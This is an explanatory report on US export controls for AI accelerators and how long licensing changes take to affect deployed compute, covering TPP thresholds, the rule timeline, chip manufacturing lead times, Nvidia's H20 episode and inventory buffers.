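# Manufacturing lead times for AI accelerators and how fast licensing changes affect deployed compute

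## AI accelerators, export licences and the steps between a rule and a running cluster

Export controls on AI accelerators restrict who may buy the processors used to train and run large AI models. The United States has applied such controls since October 2022, mainly to limit what China can buy, and has tightened, loosened and rewritten them several times since. Each change has a legal date, but the computing power available to developers changes later. The delay depends on factories, warehouses, customs offices and data centres as well as on the text of the rule. How long after a rule changes does usable compute change, and by how much?

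### What an accelerator consists of

An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, with its own fast memory. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for video games and suit AI because they perform thousands of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs the H100 and H200, which come up repeatedly in the disputes over China. Its rival AMD sells the comparable MI325X, and neither company owns a factory that could make these chips.

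Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Each wafer yields a few dozen processor dies; the H100's die measures about eight square centimetres. Three other firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the die and supply it with data. Joining the die and memory on one base is a separate specialised step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of that too, under the name CoWoS. The result is a package, which is what people usually mean by "a chip".

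Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron mount the packages on boards, often eight to a board. They, or server companies such as Dell and Supermicro, then add ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and cooling to make a server. Nvidia sells its newer designs as whole racks of 72 GPUs. Many servers on one fast network make a cluster.

A shortage of any one part delays the finished product, and a government can restrict exports of a part as well as the whole. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US export controls, restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A Chinese firm that cannot buy HBM has trouble finishing accelerators of its own design, even if it has the dies. The law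 firm Squire Patton Boggs read the measure as an attempt to close loopholes.

The United States can control exports of an accelerator with a Taiwanese die and Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. Once a foreign-made accelerator falls under the US rules, it stays under them even after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026).

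### How BIS measures a chip

Whether an accelerator needs an export licence depends on where it is going and how powerful it is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures this power mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which replaced an earlier formula under its 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

The basic operation in AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. According to a legal blog in the National Law Review (2026), total processing performance (TPP) is twice the peak number of these operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. The factor of two follows data sheets, which count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, and multiplying by it puts fast, coarse arithmetic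 and slower, finer arithmetic on one scale.

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. So:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The chip runs at half the speed with 16-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but that figure does not count towards TPP. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it has the same processor, with more and faster memory.

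TPP can be added up across chips, so it is useful for measuring whole clusters. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656. Nvidia's GB200 rack, with 72 newer GPUs, has a TPP of about 2,592,000 by the National Law Review blog's estimate, equivalent to about 164 H100s.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak arithmetic, calculated from its specification. This suits regulators because anyone can check the calculation, but TPP is only a rough guide to how much work a cluster does. An H200 runs many models faster than an H100 with the same TPP because its processor spends less time waiting for data.

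Under the 2023 thresholds, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more came under the main control. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. BIS also wanted to catch smaller chips that buyers could combine, so it added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 came under the main control if its density was 5.92 or more. A second, lower band covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then brought out the H20 for Chinese customers, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the 2,400 and 3.2 limits.

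### Licence requirement and review policy

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer, often with conditions. A licence requirement means the seller must apply for that permission. BIS and the other departments involved then decide whether to grant it, using a standard called the review policy.

Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to make an exception. Under case-by-case review, they have no default and weigh each application on its facts, but may still refuse. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a presumption of denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations), and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a licence. It also offered a lighter procedure for chips in the lower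 band, in which the exporter notified BIS and could ship if the bureau did not object within 25 calendar days.

The H200 stayed on the control list in January 2026, but the policy for reviewing its export licence applications changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions on supply, security and testing. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, less than one per cent below the limit, while Nvidia's B200 exceeds it at about 36,000.

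Sellers still needed a licence after the review policy changed, and press reports tend to overstate such a change by calling it a lifted ban. The policy still matters before any application is decided, because few firms apply when they expect a refusal. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result of the change.

BIS can also act without publishing a rule, by telling a company that a particular product now needs a licence. It did this with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that the government had named the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth as the test, so a TPP just below the threshold no longer exempted it.

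### The main rule changes since 2022

Even the legal date of a change can be ambiguous. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the remote-access rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November 2026. The bureau filed the text for public inspection the next day, and the rule took effect on publication on 19 November, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The gap between announcement and rule was longer for the H200. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales in return for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra (2026). The rule followed 38 days later.

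The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, had no practical effect of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant it to regulate the worldwide spread of large clusters and the most advanced AI models. The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports BIS's statement that the rule had never been enforced.

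BIS dealt with Nvidia directly over the H20, so there is no Federal Register notice. The dates for that chip come from Nvidia's own statements.

| Date | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 (published 13 October) | First controls on advanced accelerators, and on computers containing them, for China | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 25 October 2023 (in force 17 November) | TPP replaces the earlier formula; more chips and more countries need licences | Bureau of Industry and Security |
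| 2 December 2024 (published 5 December) | HBM comes under control | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing framework, never enforced | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 9 April 2025 | BIS informs Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China | Nvidia |
| July to August 2025 | Government promises H20 licences, then begins to issue them | Nvidia |
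| 8 December 2025 | President announces that he will allow H200 sales to China | JD Supra |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 and similar chips move from presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 19 November 2026 | Licence requirement reaches data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Morrison Foerster |

### From the rule to the running cluster

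Suppose BIS loosens a rule on sales to China. Before a Chinese developer gains any compute from newly purchased chips, the change has to pass through eight steps:

1. BIS publishes the rule, or writes to the company, and the change comes into force.
2. The seller applies for a licence for a named buyer, and officials grant it.
3. The buyer places an order on terms that the licence allows.
4. TSMC, the memory makers and the assemblers produce the goods.
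5. The seller ships them, after any testing that the licence demands.
6. The buyer's own government lets them into the country.
7. A data centre with enough power, cooling and network capacity installs them.
8. A developer gets access and puts them to work.

The steps do not always happen one after another. A customer can order before the licence arrives, and a seller willing to take the risk can start production early. If finished chips are already in a warehouse, step four is unnecessary. Adding up the usual length of each step will therefore overstate the delay in some cases. It will understate the delay in others, because an application can wait months for review or a buyer can lose interest.

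Washington directly controls only the first two steps and any conditions it attaches to the fifth. Companies and the importing country control the rest. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express (2026). At 15,832 TPP each, these chips total roughly 9.5 billion TPP, and they had been made and shipped but were not yet running in a mainland data centre.

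A tighter export rule can stop shipments on the day it comes into force, because no factory has to do anything first. Accelerators already installed keep running, so the loss of compute grows only as expected deliveries fail to arrive. Buyers who see the rule coming can also stock up. When companies asked for longer transition periods, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that delaying the October 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. This argument applies at least as well to finished accelerators, which are easier to store and put to use.

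The last step requires distinguishing installed compute, the total computing power of accelerators in place and running, from usable compute, the part that a given developer can direct at its own work. A developer can use accelerators in another country through remote access. For example, a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre without possessing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule does not define "remote access". BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself subject to export controls. A limit on rented compute could act faster than a limit on sales because it can reach machines that are already running. BIS gave data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold 90 days to obtain a licence.

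All this allows a more exact version of the opening question. Take the usable compute of a developer, or of a country's developers together, on some date *t* after the change:

effect at *t* = usable compute under the new rule − usable compute under the old rule

"When" then means how long this difference takes to become large enough to matter, and "how much" means its size on a chosen date. Only one of the two rules is in force, so only one term can be observed. The other has to come from an estimate of what the developers would otherwise have bought, rented or smuggled. Suppose a new licence lets a company install 100,000 H200s, or 1.58 billion TPP. If the company then gives up half that much rented capacity, which it would otherwise have kept, its gain is 0.79 billion TPP.

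## How long it takes to make an AI accelerator

Published estimates of the time it takes to make advanced chips include three months, nine months, more than a year and more than two years. Each is defensible, because people use the phrase "time to make a chip" for at least four different intervals. Which interval matters after a change in export rules depends on whether the seller already has free factory slots, memory, partly finished chips, or none of these.

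### Cycle time, lead time, restart time and new capacity

Cycle time is the time one unit spends in production, from blank wafer to finished product. It depends mostly on the number of manufacturing steps, so it changes slowly for a given design. Lead time is the buyer's wait, from order to delivery:

lead time = cycle time + wait for capacity and parts − time saved by stock

An accelerator with a cycle time of six months might reach a buyer in a week if it is already in a warehouse, or in fourteen months if other customers have reserved the factory for the next eight months. Lead time also depends on who placed the order. Nvidia's lead time starts when it orders from TSMC or a memory maker. A customer's starts when it orders from Nvidia, which may have started production long before.

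Restart time is the time from the decision to resume making a chip to the first new deliveries. Stocks of finished chips can supply customers in the meantime, but only stocks of parts shorten the restart time. A restart can take longer than a repeat order because the seller may have given up its reserved factory capacity.

New capacity takes longer still. TSMC broke ground on Fab 18, its plant for 5-nanometre chips, in January 2018. It began installing more than 1,300 machines a year later and reached high-volume production in the second quarter of 2020, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Expects 5nm to be 11% of 2020 Wafer Production (sub 16nm)*. The plant therefore took 26 to 29 months from groundbreaking to high-volume production. Extending an existing plant is quicker. *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce,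 allowed 9 to 12 months for memory makers to receive and test new equipment for stacking HBM. A new type of HBM must then pass the chip designer's checks. Nvidia's took about two quarters, TrendForce estimated in *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023).

New manufacturing capacity affects licensing indirectly, since companies don't build a factory for one export licence. It determines how soon a shortage ends and how long each new order waits until then.

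### From blank wafer to finished server

TSMC builds the circuit on a wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and projects a pattern onto it through a stencil called a mask. Other machines then etch, fill, polish, clean and measure the result, and the wafer often waits between them. Analysts often estimate the total time by multiplying the number of masks by the days each one adds.

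TSMC made the H20 on N4, a variant of its 5-nanometre process, N5. WikiChip's *TSMC Details 5 nm* gives about 81 masks for N5. The design-software company Cadence published two lower estimates, about 75, read off a TSMC chart, and about 70 from Scotten Jones, who models the cost of chip processes. The older 7-nanometre process needed about 87 masks. N5 needs fewer because it uses more extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints in one exposure a pattern that used to take several.

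In October 2021, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis put the N5 cycle time at about three months (*TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5*). With 70 to 81 masks, that is 1.1 to 1.3 days per mask. If a fast line takes 1 day per mask and a slow one takes 1.5, wafer fabrication takes 10 to 17 weeks.

Newer processes take longer. SemiAnalysis expected the 3-nanometre process, N3, to need well over three months. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that N3 production would start in the second half of 2022 but bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023, because the wafers spent so long in the plant. An accelerator on N3 or a later process will therefore probably take longer to make than the range for N4.

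The memory makers work in parallel with TSMC, and their part takes longer. Tom Hsu of TrendForce described the steps in a presentation (Hsu, 2025). After making the memory circuits, the manufacturer etches holes through the silicon and fills them with copper to carry signals between the stacked chips. It adds wiring and solder bumps to the front, bonds the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back thin and adds bumps there too. Then it removes the carrier, stacks the chips and seals the stack in resin. Stacking takes longer when the manufacturer presses and heats each layer separately than when it melts the solder for the whole stack at once.

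HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, according to TrendForce (2024). That is one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers. If TSMC and the memory maker both started on the day of an order, the processor die would be ready two months or more before its memory. Accelerator companies avoid this delay by ordering HBM well ahead, based on forecast demand.

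Advanced packaging needs both the die and the memory stacks. TSMC's CoWoS process places them side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries the wiring between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the outside. TSMC and the substrate makers can produce the interposer and substrate while the die is still in the fab. A fault during packaging is expensive because one bad memory stack can spoil a package that also contains a good die and several good stacks.

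After packaging, a test house runs each part hot and at full speed and removes any that fail. The good ones go onto boards and then into servers or racks, and the assembler tests the whole machine. Companies publish little about how long each of these stages takes, so the table's ranges for them are assumptions, meant to be plausible for a mature product.

| Stage | Low (weeks) | High (weeks) | Basis |
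|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication (N4) | 10 | 17 | Mask counts from Cadence and WikiChip, at 1 and 1.5 days per mask |
| HBM, in parallel with the wafer | 26 | 30 | Low value from TrendForce; high value assumed |
| Advanced packaging | 4 | 8 | Assumed |
| Final test | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Board | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Server or rack | 1 | 4 | Assumed |
| **Total, everything from scratch** | **33** | **46** | HBM plus the later stages |
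| **Total, HBM already in stock** | **17** | **33** | Wafer plus the later stages |
| **Total, dies and HBM already in stock** | **7** | **16** | Later stages only |

Each total is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. The first total doesn't include wafer fabrication because it runs at the same time as HBM production, which takes longer. A faster wafer line therefore wouldn't shorten production time for a company that has no HBM. A company with a few months of HBM in stock can cut its production time by a third or more. If one of the assumed stage lengths is off by three weeks, every total would shift by three weeks, but HBM would still take the longest.

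### Little's law

Cycle time also determines how many unfinished chips a production line holds. The operations researcher John Little proved the general relation in 1961, for any process that runs steadily:

units in process = output rate × cycle time

A production line that delivers 100,000 chips a month and takes six months to make each one holds 600,000 unfinished chips, because it started 100,000 in each of the past six months and has not yet finished them.

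Nvidia's H20 is a real example, though the numbers are rougher. Nvidia sold about a million of them in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Reuters cited in Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production*. That is about 83,000 a month, so if each chip took six months to make, about 500,000 would have been in production at any time, as part-processed wafers, memory stacks or packages. Sales were not steady, so the true number could have been well above or below that. A rule that stops sales overnight therefore affects unfinished chips at every stage of manufacture.

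Little's law also distinguishes a fab's output from the time it takes to make each wafer. SemiAnalysis calculated that a fab with ten EUV machines could process only about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. Buying ten more machines could double that number, but each wafer would still have to go through the same long series of steps, so the first extra chips may take just as long to make.

After a stoppage the line is empty, and nothing comes out until the first new units have travelled its whole length. If the company also has to wait for a factory slot, total deliveries after *t* months are:

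deliveries = output rate × (*t* − wait − cycle time)

At 100,000 chips a month, with a three-month wait and a six-month production cycle, the company delivers 300,000 chips in the first year after deciding to restart. A line that had never stopped would have delivered 1.2 million. The company can make up the missing 900,000 only by running the factory above its old rate. The 300,000 estimate is also optimistic, because a restarted line rarely reaches full output in its first month.

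### Nine months for the H20

The best-known figure for restarting supply is nine months. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave it at a media event in Beijing in July 2025, the month Washington promised licences. After the licence requirement that April, Nvidia had voided customers' orders and cancelled its booked capacity at TSMC, which moved the lines to other products, according to a report in the technology publication The Information that Reuters relayed but could not verify.

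Accounts of what he said differ slightly. In one Reuters report, making new chips from scratch "could" take nine months. In another, which Business Day carried, any restart of the supply chain would take that long. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges?* (2025) gives "up to nine months". None of the three breaks down the time, so it is unclear how much was processing and how much was waiting for a place at TSMC.

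The stage durations give a rough estimate of how much of the nine months (39 weeks) is waiting. If Nvidia needed everything new, including memory, the critical path takes 33 to 46 weeks, so processing alone could account for the whole period without any queue at TSMC. If Nvidia already had enough HBM, processing takes 17 to 33 weeks, which leaves 6 to 22 weeks of waiting, or about 15% to 56% of the total.

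Some waiting seems likely, since TrendForce's sources said in July that other orders had filled the N4 lines, leaving little room for urgent ones. Nvidia probably had some usable memory, because production had stopped only about three months earlier. Its $4.5 billion charge for the H20 covered excess inventory and purchase obligations, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), but the company did not say how much of this was HBM. A middle estimate would be five to seven months of processing and two to four months of queueing. This is inferred from public stage times, and a good record of Nvidia's memory stocks could overturn it.

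The queue also depended partly on Nvidia's priorities. Nvidia was buying N4-class wafers for its newer Blackwell chips too, and could have given some of that capacity to the H20. This would have shortened the restart, but Nvidia would have made fewer Blackwell chips, which sold for more elsewhere. Huang said that whether production resumed at all would depend on the level of orders, which suggests that he was describing a commercial plan as well as a technical minimum.

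The nine-month restart time was never tested. Nvidia ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC in late July, then stopped production in August after Beijing told local companies not to buy them. Thousands of finished dies were left at the packaging firm Amkor, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. With memory available, those dies would have needed only the last 7 to 16 weeks of work, so the restart time varied even for a single product.

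### Lead times in Nvidia's own filings

Nvidia has given investors a longer figure than Huang's. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, the company warned that it had experienced "extended lead times of more than 12 months" and might do so again. The "Management's Discussion and Analysis" section of the same report limits this to "some products" in "some cases".

These statements concern how long Nvidia waits for its suppliers. They come from a list of risks, where companies describe bad cases because shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about. The figure of more than 12 months is therefore a poor estimate of the typical wait, but it is good evidence that waits that long have happened. Since the critical path takes at most 46 weeks, a year-long wait includes at least six weeks of queueing.

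According to the filing, customers can get chips sooner because Nvidia builds products and holds inventory before orders arrive. It also places some non-cancellable component orders earlier than its past lead times would require, and pays premiums and deposits to reserve capacity. If Nvidia has correctly forecast demand for a product, a customer who orders it skips most of the cycle. Demand is harder to forecast for buyers whose access depends on a government, and a wrong forecast is costly, as the H20 charge showed.

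Supply pressure had grown by the middle of 2026. In its report for the quarter ending in July, Nvidia (2026) described "certain supply constraints" as it shipped both Blackwell systems and the next generation, Vera Rubin. It was making commitments to secure inventory and capacity for the next several years.

### How the bottlenecks moved between 2021 and 2026

Cycle times for a given process have probably changed by weeks since 2021, while the wait for production to start has changed by many months. In October 2021, during the general chip shortage, TSMC had no free capacity until 2023. In 2023, the equipment for stacking HBM was scarce, and TrendForce expected most of the new capacity to arrive by the second quarter of 2024. By March 2024, buyers had placed most of their HBM orders for that year, largely on non-cancellable terms.

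HBM production is hard to expand because it uses so much factory capacity. In 2024 TrendForce estimated that an HBM die was 35 to 45% larger than a DDR5 die of the same capacity, and that the yield (the share of parts that work) was 20 to 30% lower. If the yield gap is relative rather than in percentage points, each working gigabyte of HBM takes 1.7 to 2.1 times as much wafer area. A memory maker that moves a production line to HBM therefore gives up a good deal of ordinary memory.

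Nvidia's purchase commitments show how far ahead it now has to reserve supply. The figures below come from Fortune (2026), Nvidia's July report and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

| End of | Supply and capacity commitments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | Fortune |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | Fortune |
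| April 2026 | $119 billion | Nvidia |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | Nvidia |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | Tom's Hardware |

Nvidia's commitments rose almost eightfold in the year after October 2025, to $390 billion, while its revenue doubled. Judging by its revenue and gross margin, the October 2025 commitments equaled about 10 months of what Nvidia was then spending to make the products it sold. A year later, they equaled about 40 months of spending at the new, higher rate. Nvidia expects to grow and so meet them sooner than that, with $272 billion due by January 2028.

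Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. Packaging is also in short supply. Nvidia has agreed to put nearly $3 billion into capacity at Amkor and billions more into SPIL, another packaging company, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). The substrate maker Kinsus is to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present size. Nvidia is expected to use much of its TSMC wafer allotment for Rubin from 2027, according to two people cited by Reuters in The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

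In such a market, a newly licensed buyer's lead time depends heavily on whether Nvidia will give it some of the capacity Nvidia has already reserved. That can happen quickly if the buyer wants a chip that is already in production. But a wafer that TSMC has started with Rubin dies can't be turned into H20s or H200s, and the chips do not all use the same generation of HBM. Switching products therefore means starting new wafers, even when Nvidia already holds the capacity.

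### Redesigned chips

When a rule blocks a product, the seller can also change the product so that the rule no longer covers it, as Nvidia has done repeatedly for China. The dates below are approximate and run from the rule to when buyers could get the chip. They do not measure design time alone, because a company can begin work before a rule is final.

| Chip | Rule that prompted it | Available to buyers | Gap |
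|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | August 2022, on the A100 and H100 | November 2022 | 2 to 3 months |
| H800 | August 2022, on the A100 and H100 | By March 2023 | Up to 7 months |
| H20 | October 2023, on the A800 and H800 | First half of 2024 | 4 to 8 months |
| RTX 6000D | April 2025, on the H20 | Mid-2025 | A few months |

Nvidia produced the A800 in less than the 17 weeks it would have needed starting from new wafers, even with memory in stock. It must have used dies already in production, or started before the government's letter arrived. Either was possible because the A800 is an A100 with slower links to neighbouring chips. The H800 is a similar alteration of the H100, and came later partly because the H100 was only just reaching customers in late 2022. For the H20, Nvidia switched off much of an existing type of processor and kept fast memory beside it. None of these chips required Nvidia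 to design and prove a new processor from scratch, which takes much longer.

The RTX 6000D was a larger change. Because the April 2025 requirement was based on bandwidth, Nvidia switched to GDDR7, the memory used in gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* reported a bandwidth of about 1,398 gigabytes per second, just under the limit of 1,400. The card also appears to use neither HBM nor the advanced packaging that goes with it, so complying with the bandwidth limit let Nvidia avoid the slowest part of the production chain.

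Fast redesign supports the view that a tighter rule gains little time. The H20 reached the market well under a year after the rule that prompted it, and a million H20s at about 2,370 TPP each total 2.37 billion TPP, as much as 150,000 H100s. That total probably understates their value for running models, because the H20's fast memory makes it better at that task than its TPP suggests. However, the replacement chips were weaker, and regulators eventually restricted them too. The A800 and H800 were on the Chinese market for about a year or less before the October 2023 rule removed them, and the H20 was there for roughly a year before April 2025. A redesign reduces the loss of compute only until the next rule, by an amount that depends on how many chips the factories can deliver in that time.

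In 2026 factories became the main limit. The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card similar in performance to the RTX 6000D, is among the most powerful Nvidia products Chinese buyers can still purchase. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them, at about $11,400 each, and that total orders from China had passed six million. Many of the same companies had shown little interest in the RTX 6000D a year earlier, when they hoped Washington would allow something better.

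Nvidia told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027, but would not promise quantities. One of Reuters' sources said that buyers might get 5 to 10% of what they had requested. In November, Stockton relayed a Bloomberg report in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. It put deliveries over the next few months at tens of thousands of GPUs, roughly 1% of orders, and the total by the end of 2027 at about 700,000. That total is 12% of the six million ordered, slightly above the 5 to 10% Reuters reported. All these figures come from unnamed people, and Nvidia would not comment on shipment numbers.

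The card needs no HBM, so its cycle time should be shorter than an H20's. Stockton says it also needs no export licence for China. If the Bloomberg figures are right, most of the Chinese orders will still be unfilled at the end of 2027 because Nvidia has other uses for the wafers.

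## Stocks of chips and parts that delay or speed up a rule's effect

Production times matter only once a company has used up its inventory buffer, the stock of finished chips, unfinished chips or parts it can use before new production arrives. When the US government promised in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, Nvidia reportedly had more than half a million in stock. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI accelerators, built its chips in 2024 and 2025 largely from foreign dies and memory that US rules already barred it from buying or would soon bar it from buying.

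### Who holds the stock and how finished it is

Stocks differ in who holds them and in how much work remains before a chip can run. The times below are based on the stage estimates from the previous section and exclude shipping and installation.

| Stock | Usual holder | Work remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Finished servers bought before a ban | Buyer | None |
| Finished boards and servers | Distributors and server makers | 0 to 4 weeks |
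| Finished packages | Seller | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Dies and HBM awaiting packaging | Seller or its packaging contractor | 7 to 16 weeks |
| HBM without dies | Seller or memory maker | 17 to 33 weeks |
| Die bank without HBM | Seller | 33 to 46 weeks |

A die bank, a stock of dies awaiting packaging, saves no time in making AI accelerators unless the company also has a stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because HBM takes longer to make than the die. A die bank still helps a company that would otherwise have to wait for wafers, and it helps far more if the company can't buy them at all, which was the case for Huawei.

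Parts are useful only in matching sets. The number of accelerators a company can finish from stock is the smaller of two quotients:

dies ÷ dies per accelerator, and HBM stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

A company with 100,000 dies and 300,000 HBM stacks can finish only 50,000 accelerators if each one takes one die and six stacks. The other 50,000 dies have to wait for more memory. The parts must also be of the right generation. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) reports that Nvidia moved the H20 from HBM3 to the newer HBM3E early in 2025 and asked SK Hynix and Micron for more of it. Any leftover HBM3 suited only the older version of the H20.

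An export rule stops shipments across a border, so the location of stock matters as much as its ownership. Distributors' stock has the same effect as the seller's while it is outside China, and the same effect as the buyer's once it is inside.

### Months of cover

The usual measure of a buffer is how long it would last:

months of cover = stock ÷ monthly use

"Use" means sales for a seller, consumption of parts for a chipmaker, and installation for a data centre. Companies rarely publish stocks of a single product, but their accounts allow a rough estimate for the whole business. In its results for the quarter to January 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported inventories of $10.08 billion and a cost of revenue of $10.61 billion, or $3.54 billion a month, which gives 2.9 months of cover. Dividing by revenue instead would understate cover at 0.8 months, because accountants value inventory at cost, while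 revenue includes Nvidia's profit.

A company-wide average is a poor guide to the stock of any one chip. It mixes raw parts with finished goods, and products in short supply with products that cannot be sold. A write-down distorts it further. Three months later Nvidia had inventories of $11.33 billion, and its cost of revenue included the H20 charge. Inventory cover was 2.0 months with the charge and 2.6 months without it. Nvidia had also reduced the recorded value of its H20 stock, although it still held the chips.

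How long a stock lasts also depends on how quickly it is used. A stock that would last eight months at last year's rate of sales lasts four if customers buy twice as fast.

### Why a buyer's stock and a seller's stock work in opposite directions

A buyer's stock postpones the effect of a ban. Suppose Chinese data centres install 50,000 accelerators a month and have 300,000 in storerooms when a ban begins. They have six months of cover, so for six months installed compute grows as if nothing had happened. After that:

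shortfall after *t* months = monthly use × (*t* − months of cover)

After a year the shortfall is 300,000 accelerators, instead of the 600,000 it would have been without the stock. After three years it is 1.5 million instead of 1.8 million, so the stock has made up for only a sixth of the lost supply. If buyers ration their stock, the shortfall starts sooner but grows more slowly at first.

This calculation excludes chips already in use. DeepSeek, for instance, could keep training models on Nvidia chips it had bought before a ban.

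A seller's stock of finished accelerators makes a permission take effect sooner. Suppose the seller has 300,000 in stock, customers want 50,000 a month, and production takes nine months to restart. Without the stock, customers would get their first chips in month nine and have 150,000 after a year. The stock raises that total to as much as 450,000, if licences and customs cause no delay. It runs out after six months, however, and customers then wait three months for new production. To avoid this gap, the seller needs at least enough stock to meet demand until new chips arrive.

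The two effects are linked, because a ban leaves the seller with chips it made for customers it can no longer supply. If the government lifts the ban within months, those chips are ready to ship. After two or three years, the seller may have scrapped them or sold them to others, and the original customers may want something newer.

### The H20 from April 2025 to January 2026

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence for China. The requirement gave no grace period for selling existing stock, as Nvidia complained in its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. In the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). It expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the following quarter.

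Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba increased their H20 orders substantially before April, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for the chip, but at $12,000 to $15,000 each, a range common in press estimates, $4.6 billion in sales comes to about 310,000 to 380,000 H20s. Nvidia sold them in a little over ten weeks, or 130,000 to 160,000 a month, compared with an average of 83,000 a month in 2024. The chips sold above the 2024 rate equal one to two months of supply at that rate. It is unclear whether the companies meant them as a reserve, since Reuters attributes the orders to demand for DeepSeek's models and the companies' own.

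Nvidia first warned of a $5.5 billion loss on inventory and commitments. The final charge was $4.5 billion because the company saved about $1 billion by reusing materials (Fortune, 2025). Some of the parts therefore had a use outside the H20.

Finished H20s were harder to redirect. Nvidia told investors that the chip had no market outside China. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told Fortune that other customers would choose something better, and that selling H20s at a deep discount could hurt sales of Nvidia's better products. Both claims were a little too strong, because Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of H20 sales outside China in its August results. Those sales allowed it to reverse $180 million of the earlier write-down, but at the same assumed prices they amount to only 43,000 to 54,000 chips.

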